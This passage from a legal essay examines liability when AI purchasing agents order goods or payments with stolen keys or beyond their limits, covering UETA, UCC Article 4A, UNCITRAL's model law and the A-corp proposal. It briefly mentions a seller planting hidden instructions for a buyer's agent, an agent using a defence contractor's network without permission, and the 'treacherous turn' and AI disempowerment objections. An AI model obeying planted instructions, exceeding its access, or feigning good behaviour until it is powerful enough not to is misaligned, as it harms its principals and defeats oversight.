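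Schultz ran its business from a Yahoo account and shared passwords. The trial judge criticised this weak security, but it wasn't enough on its own to make Schultz lose the case, because nobody could prove how the impostor had got in. If Meridian left its key in an unprotected file, Cascade would similarly have to show that this probably helped the thief.

Phone calls mattered more. Two months before the fraud on Smyrna began, someone tried the same trick on Schultz, and Schultz's bookkeeper stopped the attempt by phoning Smyrna. In a sale of goods, the equivalent warning is a new delivery address. If Cascade sent 100 tents to a warehouse it had never shipped to, without confirming the address through a channel the thief couldn't control with the stolen key, a court might well blame Cascade despite the valid signature.

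These precedents have limited force. Both Sixth Circuit decisions are unpublished, so later courts don't have to follow them, and the statute that decided *Schultz* concerns cheques.

### The same key used to make a payment

Suppose the thief instead uses Meridian's key to tell Meridian's bank to send $9,168 to the thief's account. Such payment orders fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model for state commercial law, rather than UETA. Article 4A is much less favorable to the key's owner.

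New York's text, in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), makes a customer responsible for an order that it never authorised if these conditions hold:

- The customer and the bank had agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders.
- The procedure was commercially reasonable.
- The bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded instruction from the customer about which orders to accept.

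Meridian could then avoid the loss only by proving, under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got access or information from a source it controlled. Fault is irrelevant, so if the thief copied the key from Meridian's server, Meridian loses the $9,168 even if its security was excellent.

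The burden of proof therefore depends on what the thief does with the key. If the thief orders tents, Cascade has to prove that Meridian should pay. If the thief orders a payment, Meridian has to prove that the leak came from elsewhere, which is very hard when nobody knows how the key leaked. A company would do well to give its agent separate keys for ordering and paying, and to guard the payment key more closely.

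Judges decide whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. They consider the customer's wishes, its usual payments (their size, type and frequency), the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. Common practice gives little guidance about agents yet. A customer that turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in a record to accept the risk of another can't later argue that the one it chose was unreasonable.

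New York's rules changed on 3 June 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure*, checking that an order came from a known email address, phone number or IP address (a computer's address on the internet) is no longer enough by itself to count as a security procedure. A bank that recognised Meridian's agent only by its IP address therefore could not hold Meridian to a thief's order. The change follows model amendments from 2022, and Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* says there is little case law on them so far.

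Article 4A also gives companies a reason to tell their banks about their agents' limits. If Meridian has instructed its bank, in a written or electronic record, to let the agent pay only approved suppliers, and the bank pays the thief anyway, the bank can't hold Meridian to the payment. The instruction has to reach the bank early enough for it to act.

None of this would have helped Don Hinds, because it told its bank to pay the account in Texas. It wouldn't help Meridian either if its agent paid a fraudulent RidgeLine. Article 4A probably doesn't cover the tent prototype's payments, because it governs orders to banks and the prototype pays in digital tokens on a blockchain.

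### The real agent orders too much

In the third version, Meridian limited its agent to 50 tents an order, and the agent ordered 100 without any theft being involved. Under UETA the order was still Meridian's act, so Meridian has to pay for the tents, though it also has them. If Cascade took back the extra 50 for a 15% charge, Meridian would lose about $688.

The result could change if Cascade knew about the limit. A secret limit on a human buyer's authority doesn't protect the employer from a supplier who reasonably believed the buyer had authority, and courts would probably treat software the same way. But if the agent had presented a mandate for 50 tents, Cascade could hardly have believed it covered 100.

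Showing suppliers a limit therefore protects Meridian from orders it never wanted, though it also weakens Meridian's bargaining position. Meridian could show the quantity limit, which reveals fairly little, and keep the price ceiling secret.

UETA's section 10 deals with changes and errors in messages. Suppose the two companies agree that the seller's agent will repeat every quantity and wait for confirmation. Meridian's agent orders 10 tents, the message arrives as 100, and Cascade's agent skips the confirmation. Meridian can avoid the order, because the agreed check would have caught the change. Section 10 also sometimes lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with an electronic agent, but this doesn't apply between two agents. Without an agreed check, the companies have to rely on their contract and the general law of mistake.

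### Deciding in advance whose act it is

The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) offers countries more explicit rules in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under article 7, an automated system's action is attributed according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

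Under that rule, the criminal placed the order in the first version and Meridian placed it in the third. If the key was stolen, the order counts as the thief's unless Meridian had agreed by contract that Cascade could treat every order signed with the key as Meridian's. In that case, Meridian would probably have to pay for the tents.

Article 8 is for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. It prevents Cascade from relying on an order that Meridian could not reasonably have expected if Cascade knew, or should have known, that Meridian did not expect it. An order for 100 tents instead of 50 looks ordinary, so Cascade could still insist on payment. If the agent had agreed to pay $916.80 a tent, ten times the usual price, Cascade should have known that Meridian did not expect it.

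The same article would stop Cascade from profiting from a hidden instruction it had planted in its own offer. If the instruction came from an unrelated website, Cascade would have no reason to suspect anything, and Meridian would have to pay.

A model law has no effect until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024 that all states consider this one, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt it. Companies can act sooner by contract, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses for this purpose. The clauses are a working draft of 28 May, which the European Law Institute (ELI) had not approved at that date.

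The draft lets the parties specify which automated systems they may use. If Meridian used a different one, the contract could leave the consequences to ordinary law, treat the use as a breach, or make Meridian accept the results and compensate Cascade for any loss.

It also offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome, and the choice among them could decide the dispute over the 50-tent limit. One compares the agent's action with the limits stated in the contract. Another depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, and an order for 100 tents would probably count as expected. The third compares the action with the limits the user set, so the order could count as unexpected even if Cascade had never seen the limit. A supplier should be wary of agreeing to this third definition unless it can see the buyer's settings.

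Such clauses suit companies that already trade with each other or belong to the same platform. The refrigerator distributor and the hotel chain have no contract that could include them.

### The European Business Wallet

The European Union's proposed Business Wallet would mainly improve the evidence. A company could use it to prove its identity, verify another company's, share licences and certificates, and sign, timestamp and seal documents, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities*. Biometric Update's *EU Council advances business wallet framework for corporate digital identity* adds that companies could use it to manage who may represent them.

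If Cascade required proof from a wallet, an impostor who had only Meridian's name would fail the check, but a thief who controlled Meridian's wallet could pass it. Two companies could also make a wallet signature their agreed procedure under article 7 of the model law.

The European Commission proposed the wallet on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position on 9 June 2026, before the European Parliament had adopted its own. MLex's *EU governments back European business wallets, paving way for Parliament talks* (2026) reported that the target was a final deal by the end of the year.

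### A legal entity that agents would run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of registered company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Identifiable people would own it, and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Existing company law is an obstacle, since Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human.

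Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give it to a managing agent, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. An act would bind the A-corp only if it carried the certificate.

The certificate would link every act to a human owner, and Arbel and colleagues call this link thin identity. They also want the law to reward and punish agents directly. For that, courts need thick identity, a way to tell which agents form a lasting unit with common goals. This is hard because agents copy themselves, merge and disappear. In their opening example, a household's agent makes 17 copies of itself to improve the internet connection. Some agent in the chain uses a defence contractor's network without permission, and three months later nobody can establish which one was responsible.

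The A-corp proposal relies on incentives to solve this problem. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp would hold both. The agents in charge would therefore share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose agents chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

If a criminal orders the tents using only the A-corp's name, the A-corp owes nothing, because the criminal has no certificate. If the A-corp's real agent places the order with the certificate, the A-corp has to pay. It would probably also have to pay if a thief placed the order with a stolen certificate, since the certificate is what gives an act legal effect.

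Cascade might still not get all its money. If the A-corp had only $2,000, Cascade would be $7,168 short unless a court also held the owners responsible. Arbel and colleagues would allow that where the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm. Their proposal also relies on A-corps failing, and an A-corp that runs out of money leaves its suppliers' last bills unpaid. A minimum capital or insurance requirement would reduce both problems.

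One of three objections that Arbel and colleagues consider is that the plan treats software as if it were human. They reply that an agent only has to respond to incentives, whether or not it is conscious. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom they quote, thinks the law need only divide rights and duties among people. That would be enough for Cascade, which wants someone to pay it $9,168 and gains little from punishing an agent.

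Another objection is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to behave badly. The threat of damages no longer deters an A-corp once it has put its assets out of reach.

The objection about AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment is more serious. A-corps could accumulate wealth until people had little say in the economy. The proposal depends on letting agents manage property, and a human owner who never looks at the accounts would be a weak check on them.

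### What each side should have recorded

GLEIF argues that existing law can already allocate liability for agents, and that companies mainly need better ways to prove who delegated what. The email cases support this. In *Schultz*, neither company could show how the impostor had got in, so the outcome depended on the missing phone call.

| Question in court | Records Meridian needs | Records Cascade needs |
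|---|---|---|
| Did Meridian's agent place the order? | A complete log of the orders that its agents signed | The signed order as it arrived, with the agent's proof that it held the key |
| Did somebody steal the key? | Where Meridian kept it, who used it, and when it discovered and reported the theft | The time and result of the last revocation check |
| What could the agent do? | The mandate in force that day | The mandate that the agent presented |
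| Did anyone miss a warning? | Earlier fraud attempts, and whom it told | Any new delivery address, and who confirmed it on which number |

Meridian has the harder job, because it must prove that it did not send the order. A log without the order in it is convincing only if Meridian can show that nobody deleted an entry. To help show this, Meridian could have an outside service timestamp a fingerprint of the log every hour. Cascade should keep the exact message, not only its language model's summary, since nobody can verify a signature against a summary.

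After a key is stolen, who bears the loss can depend on whether the notice withdrawing it arrived before the goods shipped. Under UETA's section 15, a message normally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for such messages, in a form that the system can process, even if no one reads it. If Meridian's notice withdrawing the key reaches the right address at 2:10 a.m. and Cascade ships the tents at six, Cascade will struggle to claim that it didn't know. A notice to the wrong inbox might not count. Meridian should keep a copy of the notice as well as the automatic receipt, because the receipt proves only that a message arrived, not what it contained.

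Agents also need to exchange their terms in a form that both sides can save. Under section 8, a company can't enforce an electronic record against another company that it prevented from storing the record. If a seller's agent shows the seller's conditions only during a session and then deletes them, the seller could lose the right to enforce them.

A dispute with the bank requires other evidence. The bank needs a record of the procedures it offered, the one Meridian chose, and each step it took before paying. Meridian needs a copy of the limits it gave the bank, proof of when the bank received them, and access logs detailed enough to suggest that the leak came from somewhere else.

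In the United States, companies generally have four years to sue over a sale of goods. Cascade's invoice is due in thirty days, so if Meridian deletes its agents' logs every month, its evidence may be gone before anyone notices the order was false.
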